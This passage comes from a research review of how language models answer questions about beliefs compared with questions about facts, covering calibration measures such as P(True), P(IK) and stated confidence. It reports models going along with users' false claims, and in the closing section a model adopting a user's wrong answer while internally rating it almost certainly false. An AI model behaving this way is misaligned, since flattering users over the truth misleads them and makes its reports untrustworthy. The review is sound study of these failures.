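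This comparison doesn't prove that checking the facts causes the errors, because something about the question could cause both the checking and the errors. Nguyen and Salim therefore added instructions to the prompt. One told the model that "your job is not fact checking" and that the question was about the user's stated belief. This raised accuracy on false statements from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" combined. Telling the model to check the facts instead lowered accuracy to 37.2%.

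Most of the first instruction's improvement came from forbidding fact-checking rather than from pointing out that the question was about the user's belief. A third instruction also mentioned the user's belief but left fact-checking optional, and it raised accuracy only to 56.8%.

The conference version of the paper, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, covers nine models instead of ten and reports a larger improvement, from 51% to 88%. The models checked the facts in 38.5% of their reasoning, and accuracy on false statements was 49.8% lower when they did. Both versions support the same explanation.

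Since the right answer is always yes, anything that makes a model answer "yes" more often will raise its score. Nguyen and Salim tested for this by reducing the model's attention to the statement while it was answering. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. Llama 3.1 8B then confirmed 71% of false beliefs instead of 59%. When asked whether the same kind of statement was true, it correctly answered no 80% of the time, down from 83%. A general bias towards "yes" would have lowered that score much more. However, the intervention had little effect on eight of the other models and made one slightly worse.

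The effect of the instructions favours this explanation over Zou's, because a single sentence is unlikely to give a model an ability it lacks. But a correct answer doesn't show that a model understands the user's mind. The model can just detect that the question repeats the user's words, as it did in 16.8% of the reasoning samples. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested also seemed to judge Moore's paradox by a remembered rule, not by reasoning about the speaker.

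Knowing more facts doesn't make a model better at confirming beliefs. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, an open model, judged the truth of statements correctly 89.6% of the time but confirmed that the user held a stated belief only 64.7% of the time. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 62.6% on truth and 87.6% on confirming beliefs. Some models rarely fail to confirm that a user holds a false belief, such as Gemma 3 27B, which confirmed 97% of false beliefs without special instruction. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed models such as Claude or GPT, so their results don't show whether the strongest current models still make this error.

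### When the user's belief changes the answer about the world

A user's stated belief can also affect the model's answer to a question about the world. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested this with about 66,000 false statements, phrased in 19 ways. They used 18 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and excluded two that knew too few of the facts.

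The researchers tested each model only on facts it got right when no one contradicted it. They put a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", before each of two questions: whether Paris is the capital, and whether London is. A model counted as following the user only if it said no to Paris and yes to London, and as keeping its own answer only if it said yes to Paris and no to London.

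Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive phrasings. Reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes the capital of France is London") and weak claims that the capital "might be" London were among the least persuasive. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the user less often than smaller ones. Models trained to follow instructions also generally followed the user less often than models without that training, although Qwen3-8B did so 18.1% more.

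Models give more weight to a belief when it is the user's than when it is someone else's. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared opinions attributed to the user ("I") with opinions attributed to other people ("they"). Across seven models, sycophancy, the tendency to go along with an expressed opinion, was 13.6% higher on average when the opinion was the user's. *BASIL* (2025) likewise found that a user's belief shifted models' own estimates more than a third party's belief did.

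Models are more likely to adopt a false belief when the user holds it than when a third person does, and less likely to acknowledge that the person holds it. Both tendencies would make sense if models treat "I believe that p" as a claim about p, which they can accept or reject, and "James believes that p" as information about James. People often use "I believe" this way too, but for models this explanation is only a conjecture, because the studies used different models and questions.

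### Why checking the facts suits questions about the model

Checking whether a claim is true is the right way to answer a question about whether you believe it, as the transparency of belief implies, but the wrong way to find out whether someone else does. If you ask a friend, "Do you believe that humans use only 10% of their brains?", your friend should think about whether that is true. But if you ask, "Do I believe it?", your friend should think about what you have said.

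A model that checks the facts whenever it sees the word "believe" would do badly on KaBLE but give matching answers to "Is X true?" and "Do you believe X?" DeepSeek R1 could score 14.4% on KaBLE's questions about users' false beliefs and still answer those two questions the same way every time. A model that does well on KaBLE by repeating the user's words can't use that method when someone asks about its own beliefs, because the user hasn't stated a belief to repeat.

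KaBLE measures what a model attributes to the user, so its scores can't show what the model itself believes or whether its stated beliefs match its answers about what is true. They do show that a model asked about belief can answer a different question, and that the choice of verb affects how often this happens. Asked "Do you believe X?", a model might instead answer whether an AI can have beliefs at all.

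Researchers could test for this with an instruction like Nguyen and Salim's, telling the model that the question is not about whether AI systems have beliefs. If the model then answered, its earlier refusals probably came from misreading the question. The instruction should not tell the model to consider only whether X is true, because that would turn the belief question into the world question and guarantee that the answers match.

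## Asking whether an answer is true and whether the model knows it

Researchers can have a model answer factual questions and then ask it about its own answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using two measures that are still common.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. That question is about the world. Whether Saturn has more moons than any other planet, for example, doesn't depend on the model. P(IK), short for "I know", is the predicted probability that the model will answer a question correctly, based on the question alone. This prediction is about the model, because different models know different things.

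Neither measure records the model's answer to "Do you believe X?" Someone who is wrongly certain that Jupiter has the most moons doesn't know which planet does, so an accurate P(IK) for that person would be low despite the strong belief.

Kadavath and colleagues used models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Nearly all the experiments used models without post-training. The tasks were trivia questions, arithmetic, guessing the missing word in a passage, mathematical word problems, and two sets of Python programming exercises.

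### Judging a proposed answer

Measuring P(True) takes three steps:

1. The model answers a question at temperature 1, so that its answers vary.
2. The researchers put the question and one of the answers into a new prompt, and ask whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False.
3. They read off the probability that the model gives to "(A)".

Calibration depends on the format of the question. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but their calibration got much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. A true-or-false question avoids this problem because the model judges one answer at a time.

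In the few-shot version, the prompt begins with 20 examples from the same task, each with a verdict. P(True) was poorly calibrated without these examples and typically close to 50%. Adding them made calibration reasonably good but made the model only slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This is probably because the verdicts show the model roughly how often answers in that task are right, which helps it choose sensible probabilities but doesn't reveal which answers are wrong.

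Another version shows the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. If four of the five agree, the fifth looks suspicious. This helped on all the short-answer tasks, but less on programs and word problems, where the answers are long.

Kadavath and colleagues then kept only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5. These were right much more often than the model's answers in general, and the difference grew with model size, so P(True) contains information about correctness. But models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones. That makes sense, since a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

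### Predicting success from the question

P(IK) requires training. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and used the share of right answers as the question's "ground truth" P(IK). They then added an extra output to predict this share before any answer was written, and trained it together with the rest of the model. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".

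They also tried asking, "With what confidence could you answer this question?", and training the model to write a percentage. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they used the extra output instead. Because P(IK) comes from that output and not from what the model says in conversation, a model whose P(IK) is very accurate might still answer "Do you know this?" badly.

The ground truth can also be misleading. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, even if it doesn't know what "composite" means. Some later papers use the name P(IK) for the measured share of correct answers. For example, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) calculates it from 20 sampled answers.

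P(IK) depends on information in the prompt as well as on what the model has memorised. The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the prompt also included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the P(IK) training had used only questions without accompanying text.

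### One question, both measures

Suppose a model answers "Which planet has the most known moons?" 30 times, and says Saturn 18 times and Jupiter 12 times. Saturn is right, so the ground truth P(IK) is 18/30 = 0.60. In training, the question appears with 18 "I know" labels and 12 "I don't know" labels. For a predicted probability p, the training penalty is

−18 ln p − 12 ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = 0.60. A well-trained P(IK) should therefore be close to 0.60 for this question.

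Now suppose that P(True) is 0.90 for "Saturn" and 0.10 for "Jupiter". The model separates the two answers well, even though it gives the wrong one 40% of the time. P(True) can then improve accuracy, because throwing out answers with P(True) below 0.5 removes every "Jupiter".

The two measures should also be consistent with each other. The chance that a random answer is right equals the chance of giving each answer times the probability that it is right, added up over the answers:

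0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.58

If the model's P(IK) were 0.25, its answer to the question about the world would conflict with its answer to the question about itself, whichever planet is correct. Comparing these answers comes closer to measuring agreement than calibration does, because it needs no answer key. Kadavath and colleagues compare each measure with the answer key, but they don't compare the two measures with each other.

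### Moving to new tasks

A model could learn which trivia questions it can answer without learning anything general about its own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained the 52-billion-parameter model to predict P(IK) using only trivia questions, then tested its predictions on other tasks.

The table gives two scores, AUROC and the Brier score. The model counts as knowing a question if more than half of its answers to it are right. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model knows gets a higher P(IK) than a randomly chosen one it doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for known and 0 for unknown. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

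| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Word problems (never in training) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

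When trained only on trivia, P(IK) ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its probabilities were far off. On the missing-word task, it did worse than always predicting 50%, because it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. The models were mostly underconfident on new tasks. The ranking therefore carries over to new tasks better than the probabilities do, and a P(IK) of 30% on a new task may not mean a 30% chance of being right.

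### Knowing yourself or knowing which questions are hard

P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is for anyone. A teacher can predict that most pupils will know the capital of France and few will know the capital of Burkina Faso, without knowing anything about a particular pupil. If so, P(IK) is another world question, about how hard questions are.

Kadavath and colleagues tested for this problem with two 12-billion-parameter models of the same design. Model A had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and Model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Questions that only one model answered correctly are informative because general difficulty can't explain why one model succeeded and the other failed. There were 650 that only A got right and 826 that only B got right.

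Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions that only it got right and 0.41 on those that only Model B got right. Model B's average was 0.48 on the questions that only it got right and 0.41 on those that only Model A got right. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, as it should be, but the differences are small.

In a second experiment, they trained each model to predict the other's successes as well as its own. B predicted its own successes with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 for A. Both models predicted A's successes with an AUROC of 0.863. On average, the AUROC was only about 0.013 higher when a model predicted its own successes than when the other model predicted them.

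### Newer tests with outside observers

Later researchers have turned this into a test of privileged access, which is information about a model's own state that an outside observer with the same text lacks. They compare predictions based on the model itself with predictions from an outsider, and the result depends heavily on how capable the outsider is.

In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) compared probes with weak outside predictors. They trained the probes on the internal activations of six open models, taken after the model had read a question but before it had written anything. The outside predictors used only a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. On trivia, the best outside predictor did slightly better than the probes. When both were trained on trivia and tested on new subjects, the probes did better, by 5 to 18 AUROC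 points on which country a city is in and by 10 to 22 points on famous people's birth years. No method worked well on mathematical word problems.

The activations therefore contain useful information that the summary of the text lacks. That information might still be general knowledge about which questions are hard, which another language model could also have.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used other language models as the outsiders. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two open models of similar size, to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen had learned more of the material. Without the answer, the two predicted Llama's success about equally well, with accuracies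 of 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen.

Those accuracies are a weak test, because Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right, so always predicting "right" would be about as accurate. But Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with other model families and without training. They also trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models and compared its predictions with the target models' own P(True).

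| Model whose answers are judged | AUROC, own P(True) | AUROC, trained outsider | Calibration error, own P(True) | Calibration error, trained outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | 0.849 | 0.200 | 0.025 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.876 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.074 | 0.029 |

The comparison gives the outside model an advantage, because it was trained on thousands of graded answers and P(True) involved no training. But none of those answers came from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B, so what it had learned about how models generally go wrong predicted whether their answers were correct better than their own judgement did.

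### What agreement between models can hide

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can miss privileged access because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They trained probes to predict whether each of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, would answer correctly. Each probe used either that model's own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. On those questions, a probe that detects whether one model knows the answer will usually be right about the other model too.

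On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, much as the 2022 experiment did. On factual questions, the model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing on average about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. On math questions, they gave no advantage.

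This is real evidence of model-specific information, but only a very small amount. A follow-up added a larger model as another outsider. Its figures for Gemma 2 9B on trivia imply an AUROC of about 0.53 from Gemma's own activations and 0.50 from the best outsider's, both close to guessing.

The selection of questions also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. When the two models disagree, any sign that the other model knows the answer leads to the wrong prediction about the target. The gap may therefore overstate how much the target's own activations add. Selection doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because the same procedure produced no gap in mathematics.

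The subjects probably differ because whether a model remembers who won a particular race depends on what it happened to read and retain, whereas the difficulty of a sum depends mostly on the sum. Consistent with this, the advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, where models retrieve facts. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to names and nouns, the probes kept 75% of their above-chance performance on trivia but fell to chance on one of the two mathematics sets. On trivia, the probes apparently rely in large part on how familiar the people and things in the question are.

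The difficulty objection is therefore mostly right. P(IK) and similar probes mainly detect which questions are hard. They also detect a little that is specific to the model, but so far only for facts. Research on models that interpret images supports this. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found that a model's answer probabilities carry some information particular to that model, but that other models' average accuracy is a much better guide to its weak areas. Beyond question answering, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that an outside analyst with a model's record predicted its behaviour better than the model did. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, improved models' predictions about themselves but found no clear signs of privileged access.

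### Errors that look like knowledge

Even a perfect view of a model's own state might not reveal whether its answer is right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of wrong answer in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (first released as *Large Language Models Do Not Really Know What They Don't Know*). A model that has never read about Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland, which is little more than a guess. A model may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. The same association helps it answer correctly that he studied there.

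To separate these errors, Cheang and colleagues stopped the model from passing information about the person or thing asked about to the point where it writes the answer. If this changed the model's answer probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they classified the error as based on an association. For Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors were of this kind.

A probe on the model's final layer distinguished guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC was only 0.69 for errors based on associations. The probability of the answer gave an AUROC of 0.86 for guesses and 0.49, no better than chance, for errors based on associations. Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong. It learned to decline 82% of new questions on which it would have guessed, but when they trained it on errors based on associations, it declined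 only 33% of the questions that would lead to such errors.

They conclude that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. That makes mistakes harder to detect, but it is what one would expect if the states had something to do with belief. A person who sincerely thinks that Obama was born in Chicago feels no different from one who correctly thinks he worked there. A measure of belief should treat the two alike, so a measure that always separated them would be tracking the truth in some other way. Still, a strong association is not yet a belief in the working sense, and this study didn't test whether it guides the model in other contexts. It also didn't test P(True) or ask the models how confident they were.

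### True according to whom?

A different objection applies to P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues describe as asking whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)". A model trained to predict text could answer this by predicting the answer key, just as a student who thinks the textbook is wrong can still work out which answer will get the mark.

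Calibration can't detect the difference, because the answer key also records what is accepted as true. In 2015, astronomers knew of more moons around Jupiter than around Saturn, so a quiz from that year would name Jupiter as the planet with the most moons. A model that rated "Saturn", the current answer, as true would score worse on that quiz than one that recognised the quiz was old and rated "Jupiter" as true. P(IK) has the same weakness, because it also counts an answer as correct when it matches the key.

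The arithmetic and programming tasks partly answer the objection that P(True) only tracks what people say. Nobody has written down the sum of every pair of five-digit numbers, so a model can't always recall what people say about it, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones in these tasks too, so it can't be merely a memory of popular opinion. But anyone who checked the sums would accept the same answers, so these tasks can't separate what is true from what people would accept as true. Kadavath and colleagues concede that their analysis doesn't distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". Herrmann and Levinstein worry that a probe for truth may have found "most Westerners believe it" instead, and that worry applies to P(True) as well.

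This matters for comparing world questions with belief questions. Suppose a model represents a widely accepted claim as false. It might give the accepted answer when asked whether the claim is true, as it would in an exam, but say it doesn't believe the claim when asked for its own view. Its stated disbelief would be sincere, and the belief question would be the better guide to what the model represents as true. None of the experiments here shows a model doing this, but their questions could not have revealed it.

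### Whose answer it is

Whether an answer is true doesn't depend on who gave it, so P(True) shouldn't either. The models without post-training in the 2022 study had no explicit way to tell their own words from text supplied by someone else. Chat models have one, because special markers show which parts of a conversation come from the user and which come from the assistant.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They took MMLU questions with four options and asked six open chat models about each option in turn, presenting it either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. P(True) was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, with gaps ranging from 7 points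 for Qwen3 30B to 31 for Gemma 3 4B. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the gap was 7.6 points. The models' stated confidence was also higher for answers presented as their own.

The models' extra confidence in answers presented as their own wasn't justified in this experiment. A model that gets 75% of questions right has some reason to trust an answer it chose, but the models hadn't chosen most of these answers. The researchers attributed all four options to them, including the three wrong ones. Calibration was also worse when an answer was presented as the model's own.

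The confidences were also inconsistent with each other. Only one of the four options can be right, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. Depending on how Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence, the average total was about 198% to 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and fell to about 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that models tend to go along with users' opinions, because the user in this experiment didn't express one. The message only presented a multiple-choice question and an answer. A user who wrote "I'm sure it's B" might well have raised the model's confidence in B.

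Post-training worsens the calibration of P(True) more than the attribution does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) was worse calibrated in all six chat models than in the versions without post-training. For Gemma 3 27B, the calibration error rose from 4 to 32 percentage points. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of an early post-trained model on three tests by raising the temperature to 2.5, which makes extreme probabilities more moderate. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that changing the temperature can't fix.

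Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking how likely it is to be right. On MMLU, this reduced the calibration error of P(True) by an average of 9.8 points without retraining. For a comparison between "Is X true?" and "Do you believe X?", the same precaution would mean stating X in the same place in both prompts, without attributing it to anyone. Otherwise the answers might differ because X appears to come from a different source in each prompt.

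## Confidence in words compared with confidence in probabilities

"How sure are you?" is a belief question whose answer comes in degrees. The model's reply is its stated confidence, which can be a number such as "90%" or a phrase such as "almost certain". Researchers compare it with the token probability of the answer, P(True) and sample agreement, none of which require the model to describe itself.

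The prompts often don't clearly separate belief questions from world questions, so a stated confidence can answer either kind, depending on the prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked for a score from 0 to 10, where 0 meant no belief in the answer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked for the probability that the answer is correct, without mentioning the model's attitude.

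### Four numbers for one answer

Suppose a user asks a chat model "Who directed *Fight Club*?" and it answers "David Fincher". *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses this example, but the figures here are invented.

| Measure | How the researcher gets it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Multiply the probability of "David" (0.50) by that of "Fincher" after "David" (0.98) | 0.49 |
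| P(True) | Ask whether the answer is true and read the probability of "True" | 0.85 |
| Sample agreement | Ask 20 times and count the answers that name Fincher (19) | 0.95 |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | 0.99 |

The token probability is the lowest because the model could also have begun with "The film's director was", which makes the same claim but takes probability away from "David". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, object to token probabilities because these reflect uncertainty about how to express a claim as well as uncertainty about the claim itself. Many researchers adjust for the length of the answer by taking the geometric mean, which here is √0.49 = 0.70, so "the token probability of the answer" can mean either 0.49 or 0.70.

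Sample agreement avoids the problem of wording if the researcher groups answers by meaning. But agreement isn't the same as confidence. For example, a person who is only 60% sure that Fincher directed the film, but has no better candidate, will name him every time.

Fincher did direct *Fight Club*, but one right answer doesn't show that 0.99 is the best of the four numbers, because a right answer is compatible with any confidence above zero. Judging calibration takes many answers, and the early studies that collected them reached different conclusions about which measure is best.

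### The early verdicts

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. The training data paired each of about 10,000 additions and subtractions with GPT-3's answer and a target confidence, which was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. They then tested the model on other kinds of problem and scored its stated confidence with the Brier score (lower is better).

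| Measure | Questions with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same confidence every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best measure on one test and no better than a constant on the other. Lin and colleagues warn that a model could be well calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without reporting any state of its own. They think this is unlikely for GPT-3 because its strengths in arithmetic differ from people's. Another doubt is that the training labels assigned the same confidence to every problem of a given type, so the model may have learned which types it often gets wrong rather than its confidence in a particular answer.

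Tian and colleagues tested chat models without any special training and concluded that their stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for what they call the model's conditional probability and 0.164 for P(True). But they couldn't see ChatGPT's token probabilities, so they estimated the conditional probability from ten sampled answers. Their result therefore shows that stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among samples. The difference was also mostly in the scale of the confidence scores, since the two methods were nearly equal at picking out the right answers, scoring 0.879 and 0.869 on a measure of that ability.

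*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) reports that models are highly overconfident when they state their confidence in words, and that sampling several answers makes it easier to predict which are wrong.

### Changing the procedure but not the answer

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, offer one reason for such conflicts. The token probability of an answer depends on the text before it, so a researcher can change the result of a comparison by reading the probability after a different prompt. They tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which gives 20 combinations. The procedure had three steps:

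1. They asked the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct.
2. They recorded the guess, the stated probability and whether the guess was right, and kept all three fixed.
3. They read the token probability of that same guess after several prompts. One was the original prompt, and another was just the question followed by "Answer:".

| Prompt before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
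|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| Original prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did when the researchers read the probability after the bare question, but worse when they read it after the original prompt. Changing the prompt shifted the difference between the two AUROCs by an average of 0.189, while the difference after the bare question averaged 0.145. For calibration error, the average shift was 0.287 and the average difference after the bare question was 0.304. On each metric, the better signal switched in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only switches that sampling error is unlikely to explain.

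Token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt, so which prompt gave better calibration depended largely on how often the model was right. A model that gets most questions right will tend to look well calibrated if its probabilities are high.

The bare question is the less sensible of the two prompts, though, because a chat model often answers it with a full sentence. That probably explains why a short guess gets so little probability there. Kim and Kang also tried a prompt that asked for a short guess without mentioning confidence. With that prompt, token probability was slightly ahead of stated confidence, by 0.019, and going from it to the original prompt produced no clear switches. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from measuring an answer's probability at a point where the model would not have written that answer.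 Published studies differ on where they measure it, and some don't report this choice.

A model's stated confidence can depend more on how an answer is spelled than on whether it is right. In a separate test, Kim and Kang wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability that the answer was right. Stated confidence rose by 11 percentage points when they replaced one accepted spelling of a right answer with the standard one. It was only about 6 points higher for a right answer than for a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 68% of the pairs the right answer got the same confidence or less.

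When the model's own guess was wrong, the model gave it 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. That fits the idea that stated confidence reflects belief, since people also prefer their own mistakes to other people's. But the model was about as confident in the right answer as in its own wrong guess, and someone who believed the guess would have to doubt the alternative.

### Whether the two kinds of confidence move together

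Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability, without using an answer key. They tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks with fixed answer options. Within a task, the correlation between the two measures across questions averaged only 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A model's stated confidence in an individual answer therefore reveals little about the probability it gives that answer.

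Zhang and colleagues averaged both measures of confidence for each combination of task, model and prompt, and found a correlation of 0.48 across combinations. Much of this correlation arose because models trained to follow instructions scored higher on both measures than other models did. Among the instruction-trained models alone, the correlation was practically zero.

A correlation between stated confidence and token probability doesn't show how close the two are. Stated confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 correlate perfectly with token probabilities of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, though they are 30 to 40 points higher. Conversely, if a model gives every answer a token probability near 0.98 and a stated confidence of 0.9 or 1.0, the two are close but may be unrelated. Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence was further from token probability in instruction-trained models than in models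 without such training. It was also worse calibrated, with an average error of 0.287 compared with 0.191.

One cause of the weak correlation is that many models state their confidence using only a few high numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, reported near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, though only 57% were right. Its stated confidence was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554). The spread of its probabilities for the first token of the answer did this better (AUROC 0.701).

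Training can teach a model to put some of this information into words. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained the model to state high confidence where most of the ten were right and low confidence where most were wrong. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions, whereas training on shuffled confidences left it at 0.501. This result is exploratory because the planned version of the experiment had failed, as its training data contained almost no examples of low confidence. The trained model used only two values, 5% and 95%, and answered fewer questions correctly.

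Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency", but this figure is based on how many of the ten samples were correct, not on how many agreed. Counting correct samples requires the answer key. Ten identical wrong answers would score zero on this count even though their sample agreement is 100%.

All these comparisons change both the question and the way the researcher reads the answer. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) make the related point that stated confidence mixes whether a model registers its uncertainty with whether it expresses that uncertainty accurately. A cleaner test for belief questions would take both answers in words. A researcher could ask "How likely is it that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" in one conversation and "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" in another, both on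 a scale from 0 to 100. Comparing words with token probabilities could not then explain a difference between the answers.

### How a model computes its stated confidence

If a model's stated confidence differs from its probabilities, that confidence must depend on something besides them. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for this other source mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They considered whether the model works out its confidence only when asked, or does so while answering and stores the result.

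The evidence favours the view that a model stores its confidence before it is asked for a rating, rather than working it out on request. Kumaran and colleagues used prompts in which a line break followed the answer, and the request for a confidence rating came after that. A model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request. When the researchers copied these activations from a question on which the model was unsure into one on which it was sure, its stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer hadn't changed. Copying them from another question on which it was sure had no comparable effect.

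Kumaran and colleagues also blocked information from reaching the point where the model writes its rating. Cutting that point off from the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. Cutting it off from the line break changed it in about 21%. These effects are partial, and the researchers describe storage as the dominant route, not the only one. The results still bear on Gertler's worry that asking about a belief may create it, because in these models an assessment of the answer already exists before anyone asks how sure the model is.

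That assessment reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Interfering with the model just before its answer, at the point that determines the first token's probability, had no effect on stated confidence.

Despite carrying more information, stated confidence was worse than the average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the extra information may concern the model's own future behaviour. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will later stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

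### When the user asks again, agrees or objects

If these measures reflected a single degree of belief, they should rise and fall together when that belief changes. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested this with short conversations. A model answered a trivia question, the user asked again, agreed, or objected and offered a different answer, and the model replied once more. Tran measured stated confidence, token probability and P(True) for both replies. A fourth measure came from a probe that was trained to tell right first answers from wrong ones and then left unchanged.

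The table shows the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions, of which it had initially answered 59.5% correctly.

| User's second message | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 | 57.0% |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 | 56.5% |
| Objects, gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 | 44.5% |
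| Objects, gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 | 84.5% |

Stated confidence fell whatever the user wrote, even when the user agreed and even when accuracy rose by 25 points. It seems to have fallen as the conversation got longer. Token probability rose when the user only asked again, perhaps because an answer that already appears in the conversation is easy to repeat. The probe's score rose even for wrong answers that the model kept, so Tran interprets a higher score as a sign that the model is sticking with its answer, not that the answer is true.

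P(True) hardly moved on average except when the user offered a wrong answer. When the model switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.845, so the model apparently rated its new answer as almost certainly false while giving it. That looks more like going along with the user than a change of belief, and a researcher who recorded only the answer would have missed the difference.

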